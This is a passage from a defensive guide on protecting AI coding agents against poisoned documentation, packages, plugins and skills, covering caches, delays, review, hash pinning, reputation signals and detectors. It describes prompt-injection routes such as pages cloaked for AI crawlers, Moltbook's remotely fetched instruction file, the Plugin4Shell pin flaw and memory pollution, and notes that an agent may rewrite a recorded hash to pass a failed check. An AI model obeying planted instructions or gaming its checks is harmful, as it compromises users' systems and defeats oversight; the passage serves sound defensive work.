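| Reviewed copy | After a reviewer approves it | The reviewer |

### What agent products do now

A developer can switch Codex from its default cache to live pages with one setting. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also searches live pages by default when the developer gives it full access to the computer. The agents with the fewest limits on their actions therefore read the newest and least examined text, unless someone switches search back to the cache. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the configuration it uses for Codex internally, which allows only cached search.

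Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's models get the opposite default, live search. OpenAI's *Web search* guide to its Responses API says developers can ask for cached results instead, but an older preview version of the tool ignores that request. OpenAI's *Web search* guide to the Agents API, a separate product, also lists live search as the default.

Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, describes another Codex setting, added in June, that lets an agent search live but open only pages at addresses that OpenAI's servers approve. Vaughan also says that OpenAI sanitises cached pages before an agent sees them. OpenAI's own documentation says only that a cache reduces exposure to planted instructions, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that cached pages can still contain them. An operator should therefore not treat the cache as a reviewed copy.

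Anthropic offers developers a tool that fetches pages for Claude. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says the tool caches results automatically, may not return the latest version of a page, and attaches the retrieval time to each result. Claude Code's fetching tool keeps pages for only 15 minutes, according to unofficial documentation hosted by Mintlify, so for most purposes it reads live pages.

None of this documentation mentions a waiting period or a human review of pages. An operator who wants either will probably have to build it, for example by saving the important pages as files in the project and turning off web search.

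### What a cache does to the number of compromises

Suppose a company's agents read a page 200 times a day, and an attacker poisons it for two days before the publisher repairs it. Assume a follow rate of 10%, and count each run in which an agent follows the page as one compromise. With live fetching, the expected number is

200 × 2 × 0.10 = 40

Now suppose the agents read a cache that refreshes once a week, at a moment unrelated to the attack. There is a 2-in-7 chance that the refresh picks up the bad text. If it does, agents read that text for a whole week, which gives 200 × 7 × 0.10 = 140 compromises. The expected number is

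2/7 × 140 = 40

A different refresh interval gives the same answer. If agents read the page *r* times a day with follow rate *f*, the poisoning lasts *D* days and the cache refreshes every *T* days, then the expected number of compromises is

(*D* / *T*) × (*r* × *T* × *f*) = *r* × *D* × *f*

*T* cancels out because a longer interval makes the cache less likely to pick up the bad text, but any bad text it does pick up stays in use for proportionally longer.

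Caching does change how the harm is distributed. With live fetching, the company is almost certain to have at least one compromise from 400 poisoned reads. With the weekly cache, it has a 71% chance of no compromises and a 29% chance of about 140. A company should prefer the cache if a single stolen key would ruin it, but might prefer to fetch live if it could clean up 40 computers but not 140. A cache shared by many companies, such as OpenAI's index, could spread one bad copy to all of them.

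If someone cleared the bad copy when the publisher repaired the page, the average in this example would fall from 40 to about 6, because the bad copy would stay in use for only a day on average.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the cache refreshes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines attackers who do know the timing, in this case of the periodic Wikipedia snapshots that developers use to train models. An attacker can edit an article shortly before a snapshot, which will then contain the edit even if volunteers undo it soon afterwards.

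An agent's cache can have the same weakness. If the example page is poisoned for one hour, live fetching leads to about one compromise, but a cache whose weekly refresh falls within that hour leads to 140. Refreshing at random times lowers the expected number to about one, so a company that runs its own cache shouldn't refresh it on a fixed schedule.

Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. The content at an address can change after someone compiles the list, for instance because a stranger buys an expired domain. A list of approved addresses for an agent has the same problem. If someone reads a page in March and approves its address, an agent that visits in June will get whatever is there then. A reviewed copy has to include the text itself, and a hash can confirm that the text hasn't changed since the review.

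### How a delay helps

The operator of a delayed copy checks the live page often and gives agents new text only after it has stayed the same for, say, three days. Until then, agents get the previous version. If the publisher repairs the example page after two days, the poisoned text never reaches an agent.

A poisoning that lasts five days reaches agents on day three. The publisher corrects the page on day five, but if the correction also has to wait three days, agents keep reading the bad text until day eight. That is five days of exposure, the same as with live fetching. If the correction skips the wait, agents read the bad text for only two days.

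| Arrangement | Expected compromises, page poisoned for 2 days | Expected compromises, page poisoned for 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Live fetching | 40 | 100 |
| Weekly cache | 40 | 100 |
| Three-day delay, corrections wait too | 0 | 100 |
| Three-day delay, corrections skip the wait | 0 | 40 |

Corrections therefore need a way to skip the wait, but an attacker could describe a bad edit as a correction. Letting the operator withdraw a page immediately is fairly safe because it adds no new text. Restoring a version that agents used before the edit is also fairly safe, and it undoes most tampering. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't have helped with Clerk's documentation, where the dangerous command was in the original and the correct text was new. In such a case, the operator can withdraw the page until someone has read the new version.

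A delay works only if someone notices the bad text on the live page before it ends. A three-day delay would probably have outlasted each burst of the 2012 watering-hole campaign, but the attacks on the iPhone developers' forum and the Polish regulator's site lasted longer than that. Those attacks used hidden code, which may be harder for readers to spot than a wrong command. But few people look at pages written for agents, so a bad edit there could go unnoticed through even a long delay.

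Some pages also change every day, perhaps because they display the date or recent news. Their full text never stays the same for three days, so agents would keep reading the same outdated copy. The operator can avoid this by comparing only the page's guidance.

### Waiting periods for new releases

Software projects use the same idea for new releases. WordPress now waits 24 hours by default before automatically updating a plugin, according to webhosting.today. Some package installers, including pnpm for JavaScript and uv for Python, let users set a minimum age for the releases they install.

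Two well-documented cases give a rough idea of how long to wait. In July 2025, the official download channel for Gravity Forms, a commercial WordPress plugin, served a release with a backdoor for about two days before a security company disclosed it. In 2022, people installed the false torchtriton package over about five days. A one-day wait would have left users exposed for about the last day of the Gravity Forms attack and the last four days of the torchtriton attack. A three-day wait would have covered Gravity Forms but left about two days of torchtriton, and a week would have covered both. Two cases can't establish that a week is enough, especially since investigators can report only the malicious releases that someone found.

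Security companies examine new package releases without waiting for victims, as Phylum and the owner of the scanner in the Sophos incident did. This makes it seem less serious a problem for packages that, if everyone observed a waiting period, no user would be there to discover the bad releases. There is much less sign of anyone checking documentation this way, so the evidence for a short delay is better for packages than for pages.

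A waiting period for code also doesn't protect the text that the code produces. Of the 110 llms.txt files that webhosting.today found on hosting companies' sites, 28 came from plugins that generate the file. If an attacker compromised one of these plugins and the malicious release got past the 24-hour wait, that release could write bad guidance into llms.txt on every site that installed it. WordPress security scanners look for malicious code and don't check what the file recommends. As of June 2026, webhosting.today knew of no real attack that had tampered with an llms.txt file.

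Urgent security fixes need to skip the waiting period, but an attacker can label a malicious release as one. To guard against this, an operator can limit early access to releases that a public vulnerability database lists as the fix for a known flaw.

### How much review adds

Review can stop a bad edit that nobody else has noticed. But a reviewer who makes a mistake gives the bad text a long life. Suppose reviewers miss one bad edit in ten, and agents use each approved copy for two weeks. The expected number of compromises in the example is

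0.10 × 200 × 14 × 0.10 = 28

This is only somewhat better than the 40 from live fetching, even though the reviewers catch 90% of bad edits. If the company withdraws the bad copy after two days, the expected number falls to 4. So review works much better when someone keeps checking approved copies for problems.

Reviewers who read whole pages may well miss more than one in ten planted instructions. The readers in the ReadSecBench study missed all of them, although they weren't looking for an attack. Reviewing only the lines changed since the last approved copy is probably easier. A program can flag any new package name, web address or version number, and the reviewer can then check who owns the package or address.

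Serving stored copies of everything an agent might read takes too much work, but it is realistic for the few pages that lead an agent to install packages or run commands. The operator can find these pages in the inventory of sources.

### Pages that show agents different text

A website can recognise an AI tool and give it a different page from the one people see. webhosting.today describes two demonstrations from 2025. In August, the security company JFrog published a method for giving AI agents a page that looks the same as the ordinary one but contains hidden instructions. In October, SPLX researchers made a site that showed a false page only to the crawlers behind Perplexity and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, and both products repeated its contents as fact. In another SPLX test, a made-up résumé that only AI crawlers could see changed the outcome of AI-assisted hiring decisions.

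A delayed copy gives less protection when a page shows the bad text only to agents, because human readers never see the text and so can't complain about it. An attacker could leave it up for longer than any reasonable delay. A reviewer who opens the page in an ordinary browser would also find nothing wrong and approve the address.

A reviewed copy can prevent a website from choosing what each visitor sees, if the reviewer reads the stored text itself and agents get exactly that text. The operator can also fetch a page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. Many differences will be innocent, since companies such as Stripe publish plain-text versions for agents. A difference in a package name or an install command would be worth investigating.

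### Old text that stays in use

Every stored copy also delays good changes. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes a harmless example. A developer wanted to try a new kind of table in Slack messages, but Claude's fetching tool returned an old copy of the documentation, and Claude treated it as current.

An outdated copy does more harm when the missing change concerns security. A page may recommend a version of a package that turns out to have a serious flaw. The publisher updates the page, but agents with an old copy keep installing the flawed version. Bagmar and Saraf's tests suggest that agents are unlikely to avoid that version on their own.

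A poisoned copy can survive a repair in the same way. For offline search in ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't guarantee when it will refresh a given page, and results may not include the time when it stored the page. LLMrefs' *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search* reports a test in which cache-only search could still reach content that OpenAI had indexed more than 30 days earlier. The test was small and run by an outside company, but it suggests that a bad copy could last for weeks. If the example page stayed in a cache for 30 days, agents would follow it about 600 times. An operator who learns of a repair therefore needs to know when the agent's copy was made. Anthropic's retrieval time helps with this. OpenAI tells users to use another source if they need proof of a page's contents at a specific time.

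An agent's own notes can be another stored copy. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reads messages and websites in the background and keeps a long-term memory. The researchers put false information, without any instructions, on a private imitation of a social network. In some conditions, the agents saved it to long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and it influenced their behaviour in later sessions in up to 76%. The saved note often omits the information's source, so refreshing the original page won't correct it, and the user may take it for the agent's own knowledge.

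These are the highest rates in the study, which tested a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Still, they show that an operator who replaces a bad page in the cache may also have to check what agents wrote down after reading it.

### Agents that fetch a page on a schedule

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, which can wake an agent at regular intervals to carry out a list of tasks. When joining, an agent added a task to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's website at intervals of at least four hours and follow its instructions. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed out that users were relying on nobody breaking into the site and on its owner never turning malicious.

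The fetch interval was 30 minutes by the time *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied the network. If agents fetch the file at evenly spread times, a bad version online for half an hour reaches about one in eight agents on a four-hour schedule and all of them on a half-hour schedule. Agents are probably also much more likely to follow this file than ordinary documentation, because following it is their task.

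Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes between late January and early March, then compared those changes with what agents did. After the owners redesigned heartbeat.md at the start of March, daily posts fell by half. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as a suggestion to vote for good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Some of the other changes are weaker evidence that agents obey the files. For example, a new rate limit can reduce posting even if agents ignore it, because the website can enforce the limit.

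These were legitimate changes by the site's owners, but an intruder with access to the same file could presumably have changed the behaviour of many agents just as quickly. This was a real concern because Moltbook's security was poor. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a badly configured database that let anyone on the internet edit any post. Wiz reported the first problem on 31 January, and Moltbook blocked outside editing less than three hours later. Wiz doesn't say whether an outsider could also have changed heartbeat.md, or whether anyone had already edited posts that agents then read.

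The installation commands had saved a copy of heartbeat.md on each user's computer, but the scheduled task fetched the live file. A user could have changed the task to read the saved copy and reviewed new versions before replacing it. The agent would have missed some updates and would still have read other agents' posts live, but nobody at Moltbook could have given it a new list of tasks overnight.

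## Pinning the version an agent may use

A reviewed copy protects an agent only as long as the copy stays unchanged. A colleague might edit the saved file, a script might download it again, or an agent might write to it. Pinning the copy by its hash guards against these changes.

### Recording and checking a hash

SHA-256 is a common way to turn a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint, called a hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

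To pin Stripe's checkout guide, the operator of the online shop could have a reviewer download the text, read it, check who owns each package and domain it names, and save the file. A program then records the file's hash, the date and the reviewer's name. Each time the agent requests the guide, the harness recomputes the hash and withholds the file if the result differs. The record should be stored where the agent can't edit it, because an agent that encounters a failed check may try to make the check pass by updating the recorded hash.

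Two weeks later, Stripe edits the guide to correct a spelling mistake and add a package to the install command. The agent keeps using the saved text while a program shows the reviewer which lines have changed on the live page. The reviewer can approve the spelling at a glance but has to find out who owns the new package before approving it. The new text and its hash then replace the old ones.

A matching hash proves that the file has the same bytes as the one the reviewer read, but not that those bytes were safe. Clerk's page with the dangerous npx command would have matched its pinned hash until Clerk corrected the page.

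The hash also covers only the text of the guide, so the package needs its own pin. Stripe's install command, `npm install --save stripe`, doesn't specify a version, so an agent that follows a pinned guide may still download whatever release is newest.

### Lockfiles and commit pins

A lockfile lists the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. The project's ordinary list of requirements is often looser. For example, `^0.32.0` lets npm install any later 0.32 release, which could be malicious and published after the last review. Molecule AI, an AI software company, advises developers to save the lockfile with the project and install with `npm ci`, which uses the versions in the lockfile.

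For files in a code repository, the equivalent is a commit pin. Git, the system most software projects use to track changes, identifies each saved state of a project (a commit) by a 40-character hash. A branch name such as "main" is no substitute, because it points to the branch's latest commit, which changes as people add to it. Red Hat (2026) warns about this in its advice on securing plugins for Claude Code, and adds that what an MCP server returns can change even when its address is pinned.

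### Why pages are harder to pin

Package registries number their releases, and neither npm nor PyPI lets a publisher replace the files of an existing version. If a version's hash changes, something is wrong. Web pages rarely have version numbers, and publishers change them for many harmless reasons. A page that displays today's date has a new hash every day.

The image datasets studied in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which list web addresses instead of storing the images, have the same problem. All of them included data from expired domains, ranging from 0.09% of a recent dataset to 6.48% of one from 2010. One dataset had taken nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. The researchers bought some of the expired domains and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

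One proposed defense for image datasets is to publish a hash for each image and discard any download that doesn't match. This stops the attack but also rejects a lot of good data, because even harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those had their original hash. The check would therefore have rejected 62% of the remaining images. If the images changed at a steady rate, about 18% did so each year. Documentation probably changes faster. A dataset can also do without some of its images, but an agent that needs a payment guide that has changed must wait for someone to review the new version.

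A hash that ignores small changes to an image would keep more of the data, but the researchers rejected it as a defence because an attacker could design a harmful image that passes. Ignoring small changes would be even riskier for documentation, where a single letter can separate a real package from a typosquat.

Publishing hashes also doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two of the older datasets came with hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one verified them. Six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Three datasets published after the research first appeared still had no hashes.

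### The page, its text, or a file in the package

An operator can reduce false alarms by pinning only the text an agent needs.

| What the operator pins | What causes false alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The raw web page | Dates, menus, advertisements and other changing parts | Reviewers soon tire of the alarms |
| The extracted text | Small rewordings, or an update to the extraction program | The extraction may drop something important |
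| A documentation file in a package release | Very little, since the file changes only with a new release | The file may be incomplete, and corrections wait for the next release |

Extracted text is usually the best choice for a guide that exists only on the web, but the operator has to pin the same form that the agent reads. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, by Jesus and Morrison, describes how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare serves each page of its documentation in two forms. The ordinary web version contains a hidden instruction for agents to request the plain-text version, which omits that instruction. Of seven agents tested in February 2026, only three requested plain text by default. Two agents used by the same operator could therefore open the same address and receive texts with different hashes.

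Extraction can also remove a warning. Cloudflare displays a large banner on the documentation for an old tool to tell people that the tool is obsolete, and Jesus and Morrison say an AI crawler may take in the text without the banner. A reviewer who sees only the extracted text might then approve obsolete instructions. It is safer to read the whole page once and then pin the part the agent will use.

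A model's summary of a page is unsuitable for pinning because its wording may differ each time. A harness that summarises pages therefore has to check the page against the pinned version before summarising it.

Documentation inside a package is the easiest to pin, because the package's hash covers it. It also describes the version the project uses, which a live page may not. The agent should read it from an unpacked copy of the package, since installing the package could run its code before anyone has read the documentation. But many packages include only a short README, and a guide as long as Stripe's may exist only online.

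### Plugin4Shell

Plugins for coding agents come from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to download each plugin. A marketplace can pin a plugin to the commit that someone reviewed. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that four major coding agents didn't properly enforce these pins.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that the files they received belonged to it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The attacker could be a plugin author who turned malicious, someone with a stolen account, or a project's new owner. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default,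 so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already on the computer without any carelessness by the victim.

The vendors responded differently, as Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found when it compared AIR's account with their public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fixed version | Public information about the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | None in the release notes, though Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR |
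| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin downloads |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | None, although GitHub's documentation described pinned installs as immune to later changes in the repository |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

AIR has a commercial interest, since it sells a marketplace that it says the flaw didn't affect. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which overlooks ContextCrush, disclosed in March. But two vendors changed their software in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

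AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent is what fetches the files for the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a remedy that adds one check to the agent. After the download, the agent identifies the commit it received and stops if that isn't the pinned one.

An operator could easily have tested for this flaw and missed it. If they had pinned a commit that didn't exist, the agent would probably have reported an error, and the pin would have seemed to work. A better test is to let an installation succeed and then compare the installed files with a separate copy of the reviewed version.

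The quiet fix in Claude Code also shows a risk of pinning the harness itself. A company that kept an older version until the release notes mentioned a security fix would have stayed vulnerable for the three months between the release and AIR's disclosure. Even after the disclosure, Digital Matters found no vendor advisory and no entry in the public numbering system for vulnerabilities, so a scanner that relies on those might not have flagged the older version.

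### Signatures and provenance

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who made it. A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved the file. A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from, such as the code repository and the automated process that built it. npm has accepted provenance records since 2023 and PyPI since 2024, but publishers don't have to provide them.

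Agents don't seem to use this information. Bagmar and Saraf found that no coding agent called Sigstore, a service for signing software and verifying signatures, before installing a package. They also found that none called pip-audit, which checks Python packages for known vulnerabilities. The operator has to add these checks to the harness.

The malicious Ultralytics releases came from the project's own automated workflow, so a provenance record could have correctly named both the project and the workflow. A pin to an earlier release would have kept the malicious ones out because their bytes differed from those of the pinned release. A pin doesn't help an agent choose a package for the first time, but a provenance record can show whether a package with a convincing name comes from the expected project.

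Some proposals for agents rely on an address instead of a signature. A March 2026 draft on the website of the internet standards body, IETF (2026), lets a skill declare a trusted location, such as an organisation's GitHub account. Agents must reject the skill if its address is outside that location. This prevents some imitations, but an intruder who takes over the account can change the skill without changing its address. AIR reports that such repository takeovers affected 925 skills used by 134,000 agents.

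### Hashes in Cloudflare's skill index

Cloudflare's *Agent Skills Discovery via Well-Known URIs* (2026) proposes a standard index in which a website lists the agent skills it offers. The first draft, from January, had no hashes, but the current draft, updated in March, requires a SHA-256 hash for each skill. A program that downloads a skill must compute the file's hash and reject the file if it doesn't match the listed one.

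The website publishes both the skill and the index containing its hash, so the index doesn't protect against an intruder who can edit both to make them match. The hash is more useful when the skill is stored on a separate server and the intruder controls only that server, or when something damages the file in transit.

Matching a skill to its hash in the index doesn't pin it either, because a new release puts a new hash in the index, and a program that follows the draft can accept the new version and its hash. To pin the skill, the operator has to record its hash when reviewing it and check later downloads against that record. The operator should also keep the reviewed file. Pillar Security describes an attacker who took over a software project and deleted 97 releases, along with the checksums (hashes) that users could have checked them against.

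*Ship agent skills like packages*, by Evil Martians, a software consultancy that publishes skills in this format, describes the work involved. If a publisher lists the hash of a file in someone else's repository, the next edit there breaks the match, and installers refuse the skill until the publisher updates the index. The company avoids this by copying each skill to its own website and computing the hash in the same step. It acknowledges that this process would also copy and hash a malicious edit. Even repackaging an unchanged skill can change its hash, because the archive stores details such as file times.

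Evil Martians offers four installation methods, but only one verifies the hash before saving any files. An operator who wants this protection therefore has to specify the installer as well as the skill.

The draft covers skills, not ordinary web pages, but a skill's archive may include reference documentation. A publisher could therefore give agents a complete guide with a hash, which llms.txt doesn't provide. However, agents may give a guide that arrives as part of a skill more authority than a page they looked up.

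### Choosing pins and renewing them

Every pin creates work because someone has to review each change. Suppose the shop pins the text of 20 guides, each guide changes twice a month, and a review takes ten minutes. Reviews would then take 400 minutes a month, or nearly seven hours. If only five of the guides lead to installations or commands, pinning just those would cut the time to 100 minutes. If the shop instead pinned 20 raw pages that display the current date, the daily date change would produce about 600 mismatches a month, and the reviewer would soon start approving them unread.

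Packages, plugins and skills are the best things to pin first, because they can put code on the computer and the tools for pinning them already exist. Instruction files and the few guides that lead the agent to run commands come next. Pinning a Wikipedia article that an agent uses only for facts probably isn't worth the effort. If the operator can't pin something, such as the answers from someone else's MCP server, it makes more sense to limit what the agent may do after reading it.

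The reviewer should understand the software and should not be the person who wants the update. An agent can help with the review, but its approval shouldn't be enough, because it has to read the new text and a poisoned page could influence its review.

Pinning a version also keeps its flaws in use. If the shop renews its package pins every 90 days and a vulnerability becomes public at a random time between renewals, the vulnerable version stays in use for another 45 days on average. The operator can't rely on the agent to flag the problem, since the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested missed vulnerable versions almost everywhere. The operator can shorten this period by checking the lockfile against a vulnerability database every day and renewing the affected pin as soon as a fix appears. Other updates can wait for the regular review.

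Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates where the agent doesn't fully verify what it downloads. This is sensible for an unpatched agent, but someone then has to install the plugins' security fixes by hand. If nobody has time to renew a pin, the operator should consider removing the plugin or package, because its known flaws will accumulate.

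## Judging a page by its reputation or its content

An operator can review and pin only a few pages. Agents open many others, often for the first time, so the harness needs a quicker way to decide which to trust. It can use reputation signals (indirect evidence of trustworthiness, such as a domain's age or a package's download count), or it can screen the text itself.

### What reputation signals measure

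| Signal | What it measures | What it takes to fake | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist (sites the agent may open) | Whether someone at the company approved the site | Getting text onto an approved site | Imitations at any other address |
| Domain age | Time since someone registered the domain | Buying an old domain, or using an old hosting service | Sites created for one attack |
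| Search rank | How relevant and well connected a search engine considers the page | Search optimisation or a paid advertisement | Obscure imitations |
| Downloads | How often people and programs fetched a package | A program that downloads it repeatedly | New lookalike packages |
| Stars | How many GitHub accounts clicked a button | Buying a batch of stars | Imitations by attackers who didn't bother to buy any |
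| Contributor history | What an account has done before | Months of patience, or a stolen account | Throwaway accounts |
| Trust score | Several signals combined by a formula | Faking the inputs that count most | Depends on the inputs |

These signals all describe a page's past or its owner, so they don't change when someone edits the text. They work best against new imitations, which have no past, and fail when someone alters a trusted page or the page's owner makes a mistake. The iPhone developers' forum would probably have passed most of these checks in January 2013, and so would Clerk's documentation while it contained the dangerous npx command. The compromised Ultralytics releases belonged to a package with millions of downloads a month.

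An allowlist is the hardest of these to get around with an imitation, because the attacker would have to persuade someone at the company to approve it. But an entry such as github.com is too broad, so listing individual projects is better, as in the inventory of sources. Domain age has a similar weakness on shared hosting services, where a stranger's new page can appear as old as the service.

Age is more useful for checking the names on a page than for checking the page itself. If a stranger registers an unclaimed package name, the package is new even if the documentation that recommends it is ten years old. A harness that looks up the package's age can catch this, although an attacker who waits long enough will get past the check.

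Search rank is weaker evidence, as criminals showed by advertising a copy of Homebrew's website. Some site owners also write text to influence AI tools directly. Unit 42 describes a site impersonating a betting company, with a plain-text footer note that presents the site as the only trusted source. Google found a more elaborate example that an automated search-optimisation tool seemed to have written. Neither company reports that these texts worked.

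### Fake popularity

Attackers can often inflate popularity figures by generating the activity they count. In the research that uncovered the ContextCrush flaw, Noma's researcher generated traffic to a malicious library on the documentation registry Context7. The library earned a "trending" badge and ranked in the top 4%. An agent or developer choosing between libraries would have seen these as signs that other people trusted it.

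Merchants sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024), the main study of this market, searched all public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of each other.

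They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. After removing projects that might have received a few by accident, they identified 18,617 projects with a probable fake-star campaign. When tested on a known malware campaign, their detector found 81% of its projects. They couldn't measure false alarms directly, but 90% of the projects they identified had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

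Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in any month. But in July 2024, nearly 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. An agent looking for a promising new tool is therefore much more likely to encounter fake stars than an agent checking a famous library.

Most of the projects that had disappeared seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which target a different audience from developer documentation. Only 229 of the 18,617 projects were linked to packages in a registry, and 78 reached GitHub's trending page. The data ends in 2024, and the market may have changed since.

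He and colleagues found that accounts in these campaigns rarely reported problems, proposed changes or wrote comments, all of which take more effort to fake. Such posts can also contain warnings. One malicious project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and a discussion where someone had warned about the malware. An agent that read the discussion might have avoided the project. However, anyone can post in these discussions, so an agent that reads them gives attackers another way to reach it.

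### Contributor history and trust scores

A long contributor history is harder to fake than stars, but some attackers fake it anyway. About 15% of the accounts in the fake-star campaigns looked fairly realistic, with code changes and projects of their own. The attackers behind GitVenom also inflated the number of changes in their fake projects. An attacker who steals an established account gets its real history and doesn't need to fake one.

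Attackers can also build a clean record before they add anything harmful. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, examined 240 known malicious npm packages with misleading names. In 32 of them (13%), the malware appeared at least five days after the first release. The researchers suggest that attackers may delay the malware to gain users first.

Trust scores combine signals like these into one number, which is convenient but can hide which signal produced the result. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) calculates a "trust cost" for packages in the Rust programming language, where a higher cost means a package deserves less trust. It worked well on the lookalike package faster_log, which scored 75 ("critical"), while the original, fast_log, scored 37 ("medium severity").

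The second pair was harder. The original serde_yaml scored 6, and the similarly named serde_yml scored 32, which is still only "low severity". That was a better score than that of fast_log, the legitimate package in the first pair, so an operator who blocked everything from "medium" upward would block fast_log and allow serde_yml. Comparing each package with the one it resembles gives the right answer in both cases, but the operator first has to know which package the developer meant.

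### Detecting lookalike names

Detectors of lookalike packages start by finding the popular package that a name resembles. Simple ones count the letters that differ, while newer ones also compare the names' meanings, so they can match "bzip" with "bz2file". Many legitimate packages also have similar names, so ConfuGuard checks details such as a package's description, maintainers and version history before it raises an alert.

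Jiang and colleagues report that these checks cut the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. The 13% is 72 false alarms out of 543 packages, including 80 that were probable threats. Among the 463 harmless packages, the rate was 16%.

ConfuGuard did worse in real use. A security company ran it for three months, and its analysts confirmed 301 threats and labelled 1,260 other packages as false positives. That means 19% of the reviewed alerts were correct, and they identified only 63 of the 1,561 packages (4%) as malware. Most of the other confirmed threats had suspicious names and details but no malware yet. The true share of correct alerts may be higher, since analysts found such threats hard to confirm and left some unreviewed. One of the company's customers also complained that a false alarm about its package had damaged its reputation.

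*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the contents of two packages as well as their names and descriptions. The researchers tested their detector against ConfuGuard and the older Typomind on two collections of packages. In the table, precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector finds.

| Detector | Mostly documented attacks: precision | Mostly documented attacks: recall | Cases from security analysts: precision | Cases from security analysts: recall |
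|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typomind | 74% | 68% | 31% | 31% |
| ConfuGuard | 79% | 82% | 55% | 53% |
| AgentGuard | 98% | 92% | 63% | 64% |

Every detector did much worse on the analysts' cases, which are closer to what an operator would face. Even AgentGuard missed about a third of the attacks and raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless packages. The comparison may also favour AgentGuard, because AgentGuard's developers ran the tests. ConfuGuard found 53% of the threats in this comparison, but 84% when its own developers tested it on an earlier version of the analysts' cases.

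Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who forge a package's details, for example by adding a valid link to a code repository. A detector that used only names and these details then caught 11% of the documented attacks, down from 91%. One that used names, popularity and age still caught 90%. This supports giving more weight to age, but the researchers assumed that attackers couldn't forge it and left it unchanged in the simulation. An attacker could make a package genuinely older by publishing a harmless version and waiting a few months.

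A flagged package name isn't always a sign of an attack. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a detector on package names suggested by language models that run on a user's own computer. The detector flagged 179 names as invented, but half of them existed on PyPI. Over a third of the names that existed were "pil", which is close to the name of the image library Pillow. Others included "skimage", the name programmers use in code for the library they install as "scikit-image". A harness could respond to such a name by asking the developer which package they want, without reporting an attack.

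### Screening the text of a page

A text detector searches the page itself for signs of poison, so it can catch an edit to a trusted site that reputation signals miss. Kao and colleagues tested 18 detectors on their collection of README files. Twelve were scanners from LLM Guard, a set of filters for banned words, code, personal information and similar content. The other six were general language models, which received a file and a short prompt to say whether it was safe.

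| Detector | Clean files flagged | Files with planted instructions flagged | Files linking to planted instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (scanner) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (scanner) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (scanner) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection (scanner) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Eight other scanners | Not listed | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
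| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners with the highest detection rates flagged nearly every file. BanCode looks for code, which most setup guides contain, and BanSubstrings looks for banned words, which included "test" and "hello". The PromptInjection scanner flagged 30% of clean files and 30% of poisoned files, so in this test its alerts did not help distinguish between them.

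The language models did better, and three of them caught most of the planted instructions without flagging any clean files. But these results are less precise than they look, because Kao and colleagues don't state how many files they used. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been only ten clean files. In that case, a model that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 28%.

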